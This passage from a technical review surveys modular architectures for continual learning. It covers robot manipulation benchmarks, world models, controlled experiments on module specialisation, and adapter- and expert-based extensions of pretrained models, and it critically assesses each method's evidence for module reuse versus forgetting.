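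Modules seemed to matter more on the robots. Progress & Compress with the offline update again avoided forgetting, but its shared network performed much worse than the temporary networks it learned from. Mendez and colleagues conclude that a monolithic network could not represent all the policies. The shared network was also smaller than the modular one, with about 104,000 parameters instead of 166,000.

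The modular agent learned the robot tasks fastest, but its success rate dropped after the offline update that moved each new skill from the practice copy into the shared modules. Learning later tasks partly restored the success rate. Measuring forgetting only from after the update would therefore miss the initial drop. These results suggest that storing a skill in shared modules can be a separate problem from learning it, and storing was the harder of the two here.

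### CompoSuite

CompoSuite, a larger test from the same research group, has 256 tasks. Each combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle setting and an objective, such as pushing the object or placing it on a shelf, with four options for each part (*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, 2025). Because the parts are known, researchers can hold back chosen combinations and test whether an agent solves them without further training.

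The first experiments used multi-task training and told both kinds of agent which parts each task contained. The modular network had one module for each part and about as many parameters in total as the monolithic one. These are the success rates on unseen tasks, in per cent:

| Training tasks | Monolithic network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of the 256 | 18 | 8 |
| 224 of the 256 | 41 | 88 |
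| 32 of the 64 with one particular arm | 49 | 12 |
| 56, including a single pick-and-place task; tested on the other pick-and-place tasks | 9 | 1 |

The modular network recombined its modules very well after training on most of the combinations, but did worse than the monolithic network after training on few of them. Each module trains only on the tasks that use it. With 56 training tasks, each module trains on about 14, while every weight in the monolithic network trains on all 56.

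A network can have the correct structure and still learn modules that do not work in new combinations. In the last row of the table, the pick-and-place module had trained in only one combination and was almost useless in others. Continual learning risks the same failure because a module begins with a single task.

*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides recorded experience for 256 robotic manipulation tasks. According to the University of Pennsylvania group's summary, modular methods did better than others on the training tasks, but current methods could not use the tasks' shared structure to solve unseen ones.

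### A benchmark that separates reuse from fast learning

CompoSuite's original tests do not present tasks in sequence, so they do not measure forgetting. In most sequential robot benchmarks, every new task includes something unfamiliar, so it is unclear whether an agent that learns quickly is reusing old knowledge or is just good at learning new things.

Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, address this by ending each sequence with a task that recombines the earlier ones. Their six sequences differ in what the last task recombines:

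| Recombined | Earlier tasks | Last task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | reach within each of three planes | reach anywhere in space |
| Actions | pick up a cube; place a cube | pick up and place a cube |
| Appearance | move a cube from a red to a blue bin; yellow to blue; red to purple | yellow to purple |
| Appearance | move a red block; move a blue block | stack the two blocks |
| Both | move a cube; open a drawer | open the drawer and put the cube inside |
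| Both | move a cube; close a box | put the cube in the box and close it |

The benchmark tests world models, which are networks that predict the effects of actions so that an agent can plan or practise without acting. An encoder turns camera images and the arm's sensor readings into a compact internal state. A dynamics model then predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Small output networks, called heads, estimate rewards and choose actions.

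Zhou and colleagues train the encoder and dynamics model across the whole sequence of tasks, but add new heads for each task and keep the old ones. A task label selects the right heads at test time. They reason that the tasks share the same physics but have different goals.

Performance is scaled so that 0 is failure and 100 is the performance of a hand-written expert program. Transfer here measures how much faster the agent learns the last task than it would from scratch, instead of measuring accuracy.

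### No conventional method gave reuse without forgetting

The monolithic models were DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its camera images from its internal state, and TD-MPC2, which does not. Zhou and colleagues trained both with four methods, including PackNet. After each task, PackNet prunes the network, keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free and freezes them. Later tasks can use the frozen weights but cannot change them.

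| Method | Forgetting | Transfer to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | most | second highest |
| Replay of 5% of old experience | about half as much as fine-tuning | highest |
| EWC | more than PackNet | worse than learning from scratch |
| PackNet | near zero | below fine-tuning and replay |

Fine-tuning can change every weight to recombine old skills, while EWC resists changes to the weights that the agent would need to adjust. PackNet protects old skills and keeps some weights free for combining them, but each task takes a quarter of the free weights, so 42% of the weights are left for the fourth task (0.75³ = 0.42) and fewer for later ones.

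Averaged over these four methods, the results depend strongly on what the last task recombines:

| Recombined | DreamerV3: forgetting | DreamerV3: transfer | TD-MPC2: forgetting | TD-MPC2: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5.9 | 21.6 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Appearance | 11.8 | 24.5 | 57.8 | −1.9 |
| Both | 30.1 | 15.5 | 68.7 | 1.5 |

TD-MPC2 gained almost nothing from earlier tasks once the objects or scenes changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reconstructing images makes DreamerV3's encoder keep details that the current task does not need but a later one might. They attribute the rise in forgetting to new images changing the encoder and, through it, the dynamics model's input, whereas new actions affect only the dynamics model. Differences in difficulty could also contribute, since there were only two sequences of each kind.

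### The modular model and the frozen encoder

The modular model comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic World Model*. It is a variant of TD-MPC2 that replaces the single dynamics network with several experts. If z is the current state, the next state is

z′ = z + Σₖ wₖvₖ

where vₖ is the change that expert k proposes and wₖ is the router's weight for it. An extra step makes the experts' proposals perpendicular to one another, which keeps experts from duplicating each other. With multi-task training on 30 simulated control tasks, this model had an average score of 0.531, compared with 0.430 for TD-MPC2.

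Zhou and colleagues adapted it to sequences of tasks. Each new task adds three experts and freezes the old ones, and the router can use all of them. The weights the router assigns to the experts depend on the task and not on the current situation, so the structure is closer to soft layer ordering than to soft gating.

With an encoder that learned throughout the sequence, the modular model performed about as well as TD-MPC2, and freezing the experts brought no clear benefit. Zhou and colleagues then pretrained an encoder to reconstruct images from expert demonstrations of all the benchmark's tasks, froze it and gave the same encoder to both models. These are the averages over the six sequences:

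| Model with the frozen encoder | Forgetting | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, fine-tuning | 34.97 | 38.11 |
| Modular model | 3.85 | 36.18 |

The model's modules now prevented almost all forgetting, and it learned the last task nearly as fast, but reuse was no better than with fine-tuning.

This condition is easier than real continual learning because the encoder had seen demonstrations of every task, including the last, before the sequence began. The modular model also had more capacity, with up to 12 experts by the end of a four-task sequence. Zhou and colleagues did not match the models' parameters or computation, so the extra capacity may account for some of the difference.

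### Where the forgetting occurs

The comparison shows that forgetting can arise in at least two places. TD-MPC2 still lost 35 points with a frozen encoder and stored heads. Most of that loss probably came from the dynamics network, the main part that could still change. Freezing the experts protected the modular model's dynamics, but this helped only when the encoder stayed fixed too.

A frozen module can fail because its input changes. Suppose an encoder multiplies a sensor reading by e, and a frozen module doubles the result. With e = 1, a reading of 3 gives 6. If training on the next task changes e to 1.5, the same reading gives 9, although the module has not changed. The stored heads have the same problem because their input is a state that the encoder now computes differently.

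Malagón and colleagues require each CompoNet module to receive the same kind of input after freezing as before. For image tasks, they therefore give each module its own encoder, or propose a single general pretrained encoder that stays fixed across tasks. Separate encoders keep the modules' input from drifting, but they add to storage with every task and are practical only for simple images.

PackNet's results support this explanation. PackNet froze each task's share of both the encoder and the dynamics model, and it had almost no forgetting even without a pretrained encoder. Protecting the whole path from image to prediction seems to matter more than having separate experts in one part of it.

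However, the encoder can be more stable than other parts of the model. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) used replay to train Pi0, a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, on sequences of tasks. They compared its internal features just after it learned a task with those at the end of the sequence. The vision encoder stayed comparatively stable. The layers that combine images with language drifted more in altered scenes than in familiar ones, and this gap was largest in the layers that produce actions.

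A pretrained encoder probably needs little adjustment for a new task, whereas one that starts from scratch must keep changing. This could also explain why *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained robot models forgot far less than small policies trained from scratch, even when replay used only about 2% of the training data.

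Ruiz and colleagues replayed examples only from familiar scenes. In those scenes, their model's success rate on old tasks changed by less than 4 percentage points on average after it learned further tasks. When the researchers altered the lighting, camera angle, layout or other conditions, the success rate fell by an average of 16 to 48 points, depending on the set of tasks.

Much of the information was still in the network's features. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear models to read the positions of the gripper and the object from these features. Models trained on familiar scenes failed on altered ones, but models trained on the altered scenes recovered part of the information. As with the frozen experts, the failure came partly from a mismatch between the features and the part that reads them.

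Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing their specially trained encoder with general pretrained image features, but this has not yet been tested on their benchmark. That test would show whether the modular model's low forgetting depends only on the encoder being stable or also on its having been trained on the later tasks.

### Reuse inside the modular model

Because the benchmark's tasks have known parts, Zhou and colleagues could also check which experts the frozen-encoder version of the modular model relied on. In the sequence with coloured bins, the third task shares the red bin with the first. The router raised the weight of experts from an overlapping earlier task to 1.20 times its original value and lowered the weight of experts from a task with no overlap to 0.57 times.

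The router's weights followed the known structure in three of the six sequences. The match was weaker in the other three, where the last task has several stages, such as opening a drawer and then moving a cube. This may be because the router has one set of weights per task and cannot switch experts between stages.

Removing experts gave more direct evidence. On the last task with the coloured bins, the old experts alone performed nearly as well as the full model. They also kept a substantial part of its performance on reaching and on the drawer task, where the router's weights had not shown the expected pattern. The new experts alone did poorly, and the model performed much worse with all the experts weighted equally than with the learned mixture.

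Performance therefore depended heavily on the old experts, and also on the router's weights. But as in Mendez and Eaton's removal test, the remaining modules were not retrained, so the new experts' poor results do not prove that the task needed old knowledge. Training a model with only new experts on the last task would test that directly.

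## Small experiments in which the shared parts are known

Robot tasks have known parts, but the agent also has to handle images, rewards and exploration, which can make it hard to tell whether a module learned its part. Smaller experiments remove most of these complications. The researchers write the rules behind each task themselves, so they can check whether the modules capture them. Mendez and Eaton's Objects images also had known parts, but accuracy alone could not show whether any module matched one.

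### Data generated from known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from a fixed list of rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a code c that names one of R rules. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 has α = 1 and β = 1, and rule 2 has α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 4 under rule 1 and 5 under rule 2. In the versions for attention and recurrent networks, the rule can change from one position in a sequence to the next.

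The ideal solution has one module for each rule, so the modular networks had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

- A monolithic network receives the numbers and the code.
- In a fully learned modular network, each module computes an answer and also scores how much weight that answer should get.
- In a second modular network, the weights depend only on the code, so the numbers cannot distract the router.
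- In a network with perfect assignment, the researchers give each rule its own module.

The experiments covered about 20,000 networks trained on between 2 and 32 rules. Networks with perfect assignment performed best in most comparisons, with an advantage that grew with the number of rules, and they also trained faster. The fully learned modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better.

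Learned assignment fell short because gradient descent did not find the good solution, although the network had the capacity to represent it. Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, the other three designs can compute any function that the perfectly assigned network can.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

To see what went wrong, Mittal and colleagues measured how the networks used their modules. One measure detects module collapse:

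collapse = 1 − R · min p(m)

where p(m) is the average weight on module m, and the minimum picks out the least used module. Another measures how far the modules are from specialising:

lack of specialisation = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much the rule reveals about which module the network uses. Both measures are 0 at best and 1 at worst. These are the values for three invented patterns with four rules and four modules:

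| Pattern | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every rule uses all four modules equally | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules have their own modules, two share one, and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The second pattern has perfectly balanced use and no division of labour at all.

In the trained networks, collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules increased. Routing by the rule's code alone reduced collapse but improved specialisation only slightly, so a network can fail to give each rule its own module even when its input identifies the rule.

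Unlimited data and the right number of modules made the experiment favourable in some ways. But it used the same general training settings for every network and no balancing loss, so better training might close some of the gap. All the rules were present throughout training, so forgetting could not occur. The tests on unfamiliar data used larger numbers or longer sequences, and Mittal and colleagues left tests on withheld combinations of rules to future work. Their results therefore concern whether modules specialise, which comes before whether they can be recombined.

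*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study, makes the same distinction. A modular design guarantees that the network can combine its modules, but not that each module learns something worth combining.

Modules sometimes learn the right parts. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network with four modules that learned a task built from four known functions. Each module learned the correct function up to a scaling factor, which later layers can undo. This happened only when the modules were expressive enough, and the change was abrupt.

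### The right task variables, used badly

Mittal and Lajoie returned to the problem with Elmoznino and other colleagues in a study first posted in 2024 as *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* and published in 2025. The study examined transformers, the networks behind current language models. The transformer sees several solved examples of a task and has to answer a new question without changing its weights.

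In one experiment, the answer is z·x, where x is the question and z is a hidden list of weights that differs between tasks. An ordinary transformer can answer by comparing the question directly with the examples, without working out z. The researchers blocked this shortcut with a narrow bottleneck, which forces the network to summarise the examples before it can use the question.

A simple linear model could usually recover the right variables from the summary, but the bottleneck gave no significant advantage on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers replaced the learned prediction step with the true formula, the network solved most of the tasks, except nonlinear regression. This suggests that the summary captured the task but the learned prediction step did not work beyond the training data.

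This adds a second way for a modular learner to fail. In the 2022 experiment, the networks did not assign the rules properly. Here the network had the equivalent of a correct structure, but the part that used it was wrong. The study also tested new combinations of familiar parts in three reasoning tasks. Networks did fairly well with or without the bottleneck, so recombination in these tasks did not depend on isolating the task variables.

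### One module for each task

Neither study trained networks on tasks in sequence. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, did so with two tasks whose similarity they controlled. In task A, the network receives one of six plants and must give its position on a circular dial in summer or winter. The angle between the summer and winter positions is the same for every plant, and this angle is the task's rule. Task B has new plants and a rule that is identical, slightly different or very different. The network learns A, then B, then returns to A.

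Korte and colleagues trained two network designs. One had 50 recurrent units, and the other had two modules of 25 units, one for each task, with a shared output layer. They trained both on 305 schedules taken from an experiment with human participants and multiplied the initial weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2, which gave about 3,050 trained networks.

When a network's initial weights are large, its units respond to the inputs in many different ways before training, and training changes these responses little. When the initial weights are small, the network has to build its responses during training, and they tend to vary in only a few directions. Two tasks are then more likely to compete for the same directions.

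With large initial weights, the two designs behaved much alike. With small ones, they diverged:

| Measure | Single network | Two modules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on returning to A | Fell most when the rules were very different | Stayed high |
| Transfer at the switch from A to B | Worsened as the rules became less similar | Stayed low and changed little |
| Interference on returning to A | Rose when the rules differed | Stayed low |

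Accuracy here is one minus the angular error divided by 180 degrees, so an error of 45 degrees gives 0.75. Both designs came close to the maximum when they first learned A and B. Modularity therefore did not lower final accuracy on either task, though both tasks were easy.

Transfer is the accuracy on the first six winter questions of B minus the accuracy on the last six winter questions of A. It is usually negative, and unlike the transfer measure used elsewhere, it does not compare the result with learning B alone. Interference estimates the proportion of the network's winter answers that follow B's rule instead of A's when it returns to A. If 30% of the answers fit B's rule, interference is 0.3.

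The low interference in the modular network follows almost entirely from its design. While the network trains on B, module A receives no input. It also has no bias terms and starts each question from a blank state, so its activity is zero, and gradient descent changes neither its weights nor its connections to the output layer. The only parameters that both tasks can change are the output layer's four bias terms.

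Korte and colleagues argue that the shared output layer prevents the network from being two independent systems, but four shared numbers allow little reuse. Even when A and B have the same rule, module B has to learn it again. The experiment therefore tests separation, and its most informative result may be that the single network needed no separation when its initial weights were large. In an earlier version of the study, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) conclude that modularity does not automatically solve continual learning.

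Extra capacity cannot explain the modular network's advantage, because the modular network had 1,850 recurrent and input weights and the single network had 3,100. The advantage shrank when both modules received every input, so sending each task to its own module was part of what protected task A.

### The geometry of the two tasks

Korte and colleagues also counted how many independent directions account for 99% of the variation in the networks' activity. In both designs, this number was high with large initial weights and much lower with small ones.

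Korte and colleagues then measured the angle between the planes that best describe the activity for each task. With small initial weights, the modular network's planes were closely aligned for identical rules, further apart for similar rules and furthest apart for very different ones. The single network showed a weaker version of this pattern. They conclude that modules help a network organise its tasks by similarity.

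That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design. If one module is silent while the other works, the two tasks use separate units, and their planes should be perpendicular whatever the rules are. The paper also describes the measurement inconsistently, as the largest angle between the planes in the main text and the smallest in the appendix. The accuracy and interference results are firmer evidence because they do not depend on these angles.

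### Gates calculated from a few examples

A stricter test of reuse is to freeze every weight and then present a new combination of familiar parts. Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*. Their network learns to tell apart pairs of classes, such as the digits 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. It then has to tell 1 from 4 or 2 from 3 by changing only its gates.

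Each layer can contain several subnetworks, and every output unit of every subnetwork has a gate that multiplies its response. For one unit of the layer,

h = Σₖ γₖ Zₖ

where Zₖ is the response of subnetwork k and γₖ is its gate. A gate of 0 switches the response off, and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged.

In every training epoch, the method first calculates the gates from a small set of labelled examples while the weights stay fixed. It then fixes the gates and updates the weights on the remaining data. The method follows the same order as Mendez and Eaton's two-stage training but repeats both stages every epoch. Units whose gates are zero receive no updates, so their weights do not change.

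To calculate the gates, the method needs a target for every unit. It starts from the correct output and works backwards, estimating how the activity in each layer should change to reduce the error in the layer above. For one gate, let Rₚ be the part of the target on example p that the other subnetworks do not account for. The best gate minimises

(1/2P) Σₚ (Rₚ − γZₚ)² + α|γ|

over P examples, where α penalises large gates. Setting the derivative to zero gives

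γ = sign(b) · max(|b| − α, 0) / a

where a is the average of Zₚ² and b is the average of ZₚRₚ. The value of b shows how well the unit's response matches what is missing, and a corrects for the size of the response.

Suppose a unit responds with 1 and 2 to two examples, and the missing parts are 2 and 4. Then a = 2.5 and b = 5. Without a penalty, the gate is 2, which fits both examples exactly. With α = 0.5, the gate falls to 4.5/2.5 = 1.8, and if b were 0.2, it would be 0. The experiments on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs used α = 0.00001, which switches off only units with almost no match.

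### Accuracy on old pairs and new ones

After the whole sequence of digit tasks, the gated network averaged 97.8% on the pairs it had trained on. The same kind of network reached 30.1% with ordinary training and 45.6% with EWC. On new pairs of familiar classes, the gated network reached 95.6% for digits and 89.5% for CIFAR-10.

The comparison on old pairs gives the gated network an advantage. Before each test, it received 64 labelled examples of each class, which reveal the two classes being tested. Its gates also cover the output layer, so they can suppress answers for the other classes. The baselines seem to have had no such help and had to choose among all the classes. After four pairs, a network that only answered with the latest two classes would average about 25%, not far below the 30.1% for ordinary training. Earlier work on few-shot adaptation found that a few examples can restore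 much of what a plainly trained network seems to have forgotten.

The new pairs have a better control, because Njupoun and colleagues also tested the frozen network on classes it had never trained on. It still reached 85.1% for digits and 64.3% for CIFAR-10 photographs, so adjusting the gates can fit a new task even when the network has no learned parts for it. Earlier training on the classes added about 10 points for digits and 25 for photographs. This gain is the evidence for reuse, and it is much clearer for photographs.

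The network may be reusing general features instead of recombining modules. In the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments, each layer had only one subnetwork, so the gates could not select among modules. They rescaled individual units (about 200 in the digit network), while nearly 60,000 weights stayed frozen. The gates were nearly identical for pairs with the same digits and very different for pairs with no digits in common, which suggests that the units do carry information about particular classes. All the results come from a single random seed.

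A useful further control would be to freeze the features of a plainly trained network and train a new output layer on the same 128 examples. This would show whether the gates contribute anything beyond ordinary few-shot learning.

### Checking each decision to reuse

In *MoRe*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated data streams from known hidden factors, so they could check directly whether the method chose the right modules. Each module, much smaller than a layer, represents a single factor and the direction in which that factor changes the observed data.

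When new data arrive, the system finds the directions in which they vary. For each stored direction a, it then calculates

q = ‖Vᵀa‖ / ‖a‖

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one that span the variation in the new data. Suppose the new data vary from left to right and from front to back, but not up and down. A stored left-right direction scores 1, so the system reuses it. A stored up-down direction scores 0 and stays in the library unused. The system then adds one new module for the front-back variation that nothing in the library explains.

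In seven test scenarios with linear data, the system made the correct choice in every run. Its estimates of the new factors had a correlation of 0.999 with the true ones, and it forgot nothing. Five other methods, including replay and a version of EWC, reached correlations of 0.947 to 0.985, and all forgot something. Two simpler controls, which froze the old model or only added to it, reached only 0.930 to 0.972 but also forgot nothing, so measuring forgetting alone would not distinguish them from the full system.

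The library also stayed small. Sun and colleagues presented four groups of tasks, built from eight shared factors, in all 24 possible orders. The system ended with eight modules every time. In streams of 32 stages where factors disappeared and returned, it again kept eight modules, while adding modules without checking for reuse produced 76.

This success depends on each factor always changing the observed data in the same way. When Sun and colleagues rotated the new observations in a nonlinear test, the system still recovered the factors with a correlation of about 0.97, but only 50% of its reuse decisions were correct. It had relearned the right parts without matching them to the ones it already had. A similar problem occurred with frozen robot modules when a changing encoder altered their input.

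The loss of flexibility also returned with real data. On the internal activity of a small language model, the system forgot nothing, but its error on new data was 0.034, compared with 0.027 for a fine-tuned model and 0.038 for a frozen one.

### Keeping a solution and recombining its parts

A network can remember every task perfectly without learning parts it can recombine for new ones. Suppose it tells 3 from 4 by detecting a straight vertical stroke, which only the 4 has. Freezing this detector preserves it, but the detector can't tell 3 from 6, because neither has the stroke. The network needs features that describe each digit, but training only on 3 and 4 doesn't require it to learn them.

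*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) tests whether a network uses different modules for very different functions, and whether it uses the same module whenever the same function recurs. The modules typical networks learned did not tend to support compositional solutions. Korte and colleagues' modular network has the first property by design but not the second, since it stores the same rule twice when both tasks need it.

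*Separating the what and how of compositional computation* reports a cleaner case of recombination. Its tasks consist of stages, such as watching a stimulus, remembering it and responding. The final test used new tasks that leave out the memory stage. Every stage in them had appeared in earlier tasks, so only the order was new. The researchers froze the recurrent network that carries out the stages and updated only a separate model of which stage follows which. The system learned the new tasks quickly, while three baselines that could change all their weights reached only 56%, 53% and 64% after 512 trials.

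A network can therefore show low forgetting whether it has stored reusable parts or whole solutions that can't be recombined. Freezing the modules and testing new combinations can distinguish the two cases, provided the test also includes tasks for which the network has learned no parts. Without that control, quick adaptation can be mistaken for recombination, as the 85.1% on unfamiliar digits shows.

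## Adapters and experts added to pretrained models

Most of the systems described so far had to learn their modules from the first few tasks. Many newer ones freeze a large pretrained model and add small modules that adjust it for new tasks. A router often chooses among these modules.

The frozen base supplies features that many tasks can use, so a system can do well on a long sequence of tasks even if no task uses another task's module. Low forgetting and high accuracy are therefore weaker evidence of module reuse than they were in small networks.

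### Low-rank updates, adapters and prompts

The most common kind of module is a low-rank update, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W is a frozen weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer computes

h = (W + BA)x

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B, which have r(d + k) weights in total. With d = k = 1,024 and r = 16, that is 32,768 trainable weights next to 1,048,576 frozen ones, or about 3%. The saving limits flexibility, because the update can change the layer's output in at most 16 of its 1,024 directions.

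An adapter, in the narrower sense, is a small two-layer network that runs beside a frozen layer and adds its output to that layer's output. A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors placed before the question in a language model's input, and it doesn't change any of the model's layers.

Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026), in *MILE*, trained one low-rank module per task to label every pixel in street scenes. Each module has 5% as many parameters as the base network, so 20 tasks add as much storage as one more full network. The router compares an image's features with the average features of each task and picks the closest task's module. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent:

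| Learner | Five weather and light conditions | Three regions of the world | Colour, infrared and grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task training | 66.85 | 64.64 | 59.81 |
| Independent models | 59.51 | 68.72 | 73.90 |
| MILE | 64.14 | 66.87 | 72.07 |
| One network, plain fine-tuning | 58.85 | 59.76 | 54.39 |

Multi-task training was the best method only for the weather tasks, most of which have little data. On the three image types, it scored 14 points lower than independent models, mainly because it failed on infrared. MILE came second in each comparison. When tasks differ this much, multi-task training is a poor estimate of the best achievable performance, and separate modules avoid the conflict between tasks that are trained together.

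### CLARE: when a robot policy needs another adapter

*CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds adapters to a robot policy of about 200 million parameters, which turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Each expandable layer has a set of adapters and a set of autoencoders, small networks that learn to reproduce the features reaching that layer. As in local module composition, a low reconstruction error marks an input as familiar.

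When a new task arrives, CLARE proceeds as follows:

1. At each layer, it measures how many standard deviations (z) each old autoencoder's error on the new task lies above its average error on its own task.
2. If z exceeds a threshold for every old autoencoder, the layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise the task reuses the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the lowest error.
3. If no layer qualifies for a new adapter, the first layer gets one anyway.
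4. It trains the new adapters, freezes them, and then trains a new autoencoder at every layer.

Suppose a layer has two old autoencoders. The first has a mean error of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the second has a mean error of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. If the new task gives errors of 0.40 and 0.14, the z-scores are 4 and 2. The layer reuses the second task's adapter if the threshold is 2.5, but adds a new one if the threshold is 1.5.

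At test time, each layer uses the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the lowest error, so the robot needs no task label. Each task therefore needs its own autoencoder, even in layers where it reuses an old adapter. Suppose task 5 reuses an adapter in layer 1 and trains a new one in layer 2, and task 6 later adds an adapter to layer 1. If task 5 had no autoencoder of its own in layer 1, the router might select task 6's adapter there, and task 5's adapter in layer 2 would receive features it had never trained on.

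The policy first learned 90 simulated tasks together, then ten more in sequence from 50 demonstrations each. These are the results on three sets of ten tasks, in percentage points of success. Forgetting here is the loss in success averaged over all later stages.

| Learner | Long tasks: forward | Forgetting | New goals: forward | Forgetting | New layouts: forward | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
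| Whole network, fine-tuning | 76.1 | 74.7 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Low-rank updates merged into one network | 73.1 | 71.6 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| Whole network, replay | 76.6 | 22.7 | 94.4 | 25.1 | 92.7 | 20.9 |
| CLARE | 75.0 | 1.9 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 88.0 | 0.9 |

When each task's low-rank update was added to the same network, the robot forgot almost as much as with full fine-tuning. Keeping the modules separate removed nearly all the forgetting, but forward accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower than that of the best learner on each set. The comparison did not include a multi-task run.

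CLARE averaged 63.3% success over a sequence of five tasks with a real robot arm, compared with 51.1% for replay, with ten trials per task at each stage.

The placement of adapters matters more than their number. On the long tasks, forward accuracy was 75.0% with adapters on the layer that feeds observations into the policy, but 45.5% with adapters in the layers that generate the movements.

Römer and colleagues describe the growth in adapter parameters as sublinear. With six expandable layers, raising the threshold from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters after ten tasks from 60 to 16, with slightly worse learning and still almost no forgetting. But the procedure allows no fewer than 15, because the first task adds six adapters and each of the other nine adds at least one. The count must therefore keep rising with the number of tasks, though more slowly than six per task.

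Each task also adds one autoencoder per layer. On the real robot, an adapter for the input projection has 0.38 million parameters and its autoencoder has 6.08 million, so reusing the adapter there avoids only about 6% of the growth. Total growth is still modest, at around 2% of the model per task.

The main result on the long tasks also provides little evidence about reuse, because it is identical to the result of a run with a threshold of 0, in which every task got a new adapter in every position where one could be added.

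### SETA: sharing blocks of a weight matrix

*Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* describes SETA, a method that determines sharing within individual matrices of a language model. SETA changes only the value projections, one type of matrix in the attention layers, and divides them into square blocks. For each task, it selects the blocks with the largest gradients, up to about 12% of them.

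Two tasks may select the same block and yet need opposite changes to it. SETA therefore tests whether the old change and the new gradient act on similar input directions, and whether

c = ⟨D, −G⟩ / (‖D‖ ‖G‖)

is positive. D is the change the old task made to the block, and G is the gradient of the new task's loss. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive c means that a small step along the old change would also reduce the new task's loss. With only two weights, D = (2, 1) and −G = (1, 1) give c = 0.95. If −G is (−1, −1), c is −0.95 and the tasks do not share the block.

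If enough blocks in a layer pass both tests, they move into a shared expert, which keeps training under a penalty for drifting. For every other overlap, the old version stays frozen and the new task trains its own copy. Each expert has its own gate, which gives it a weight between 0 and 1 for every token, so raising one expert's weight does not lower the others'.

The main test was a sequence of eight tasks, from detecting opinions in Chinese to completing Python code. These are the final scores and forgetting for three base models:

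| Learner | Qwen3-4B | Forgetting | LLaMA-2-7B | Forgetting | LLaMA-3-8B | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with examples in its prompt | 46.55 | | 30.29 | | 36.50 | |
| One shared low-rank adapter | 45.71 | 7.97 | 41.97 | 9.72 | 46.92 | 12.32 |
| One adapter per task plus a shared one (MoE-CL) | 47.31 | 6.32 | 46.61 | 4.55 | 53.08 | 4.69 |
| SETA | 48.39 | 1.96 | 47.90 | 2.20 | 54.73 | 1.28 |

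Adding back the points lost to forgetting gives forward accuracy. By this calculation, SETA learned new tasks 0.7 to 2.6 points less well than the single shared adapter, but finished ahead because it forgot less. Its lead over MoE-CL is 1.1 to 1.7 points, from two runs per method. This comparison also doesn't include multi-task training.

SETA's measured growth depends on whether one counts block positions or stored blocks. On Qwen3-4B, the eight tasks changed 2,517 different block positions, 46.7% of the 5,391 they would have changed if no two tasks had selected the same position. The first task added 684 positions and the last only 135. But the experts stored 5,115 blocks, only 2% fewer than the 5,223 they would have stored without sharing, because SETA usually stores two versions of a position when two tasks change it. Of 1,795 overlapping blocks that passed the tests, only 108 became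 shared, because the rest were too thinly spread over the layers.

It is also unclear whether sharing experts helped SETA. Removing the shared experts raised the final score on Qwen3-4B from 49.16 to 51.70, with better forward accuracy and less forgetting. This was a single run, and two runs of the shared-adapter baseline differed by 4.7 points, so the gain may be noise. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the shared blocks carried useful common knowledge, and SETA behaves much like a set of separate modules on a common base.

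### COMET: keeping or merging whole experts

Woo and colleagues use larger modules in COMET because, they argue, small adapters lack the capacity to handle images, such as medical scans, that are very different from the base model's training data. Each expert is a complete vision-language model with 58 million parameters, which matches images to written labels.

After COMET trains an expert, a controller keeps it or merges it into an old one, based on accuracy on held-out images, similarity to the old expert and how many tasks that expert has already absorbed. COMET doesn't train old experts further by gradient descent, but merging changes them, so they are not strictly frozen. It routes inputs with one autoencoder per expert, using features from a larger frozen model.

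COMET finished at 88.1% after learning ten image collections in sequence. The best competitor, LADA, which attaches small modules to a frozen model, reached 86.7%, and the untrained small model scored 53.1%. The comparison does not include multi-task training or a single shared adapter.

Changing the task order shifted COMET's accuracy by more than this 1.4-point lead. In three other orders, COMET finished between 81.0% and 83.8%, lost about 2 points to forgetting, and kept five experts instead of eight.

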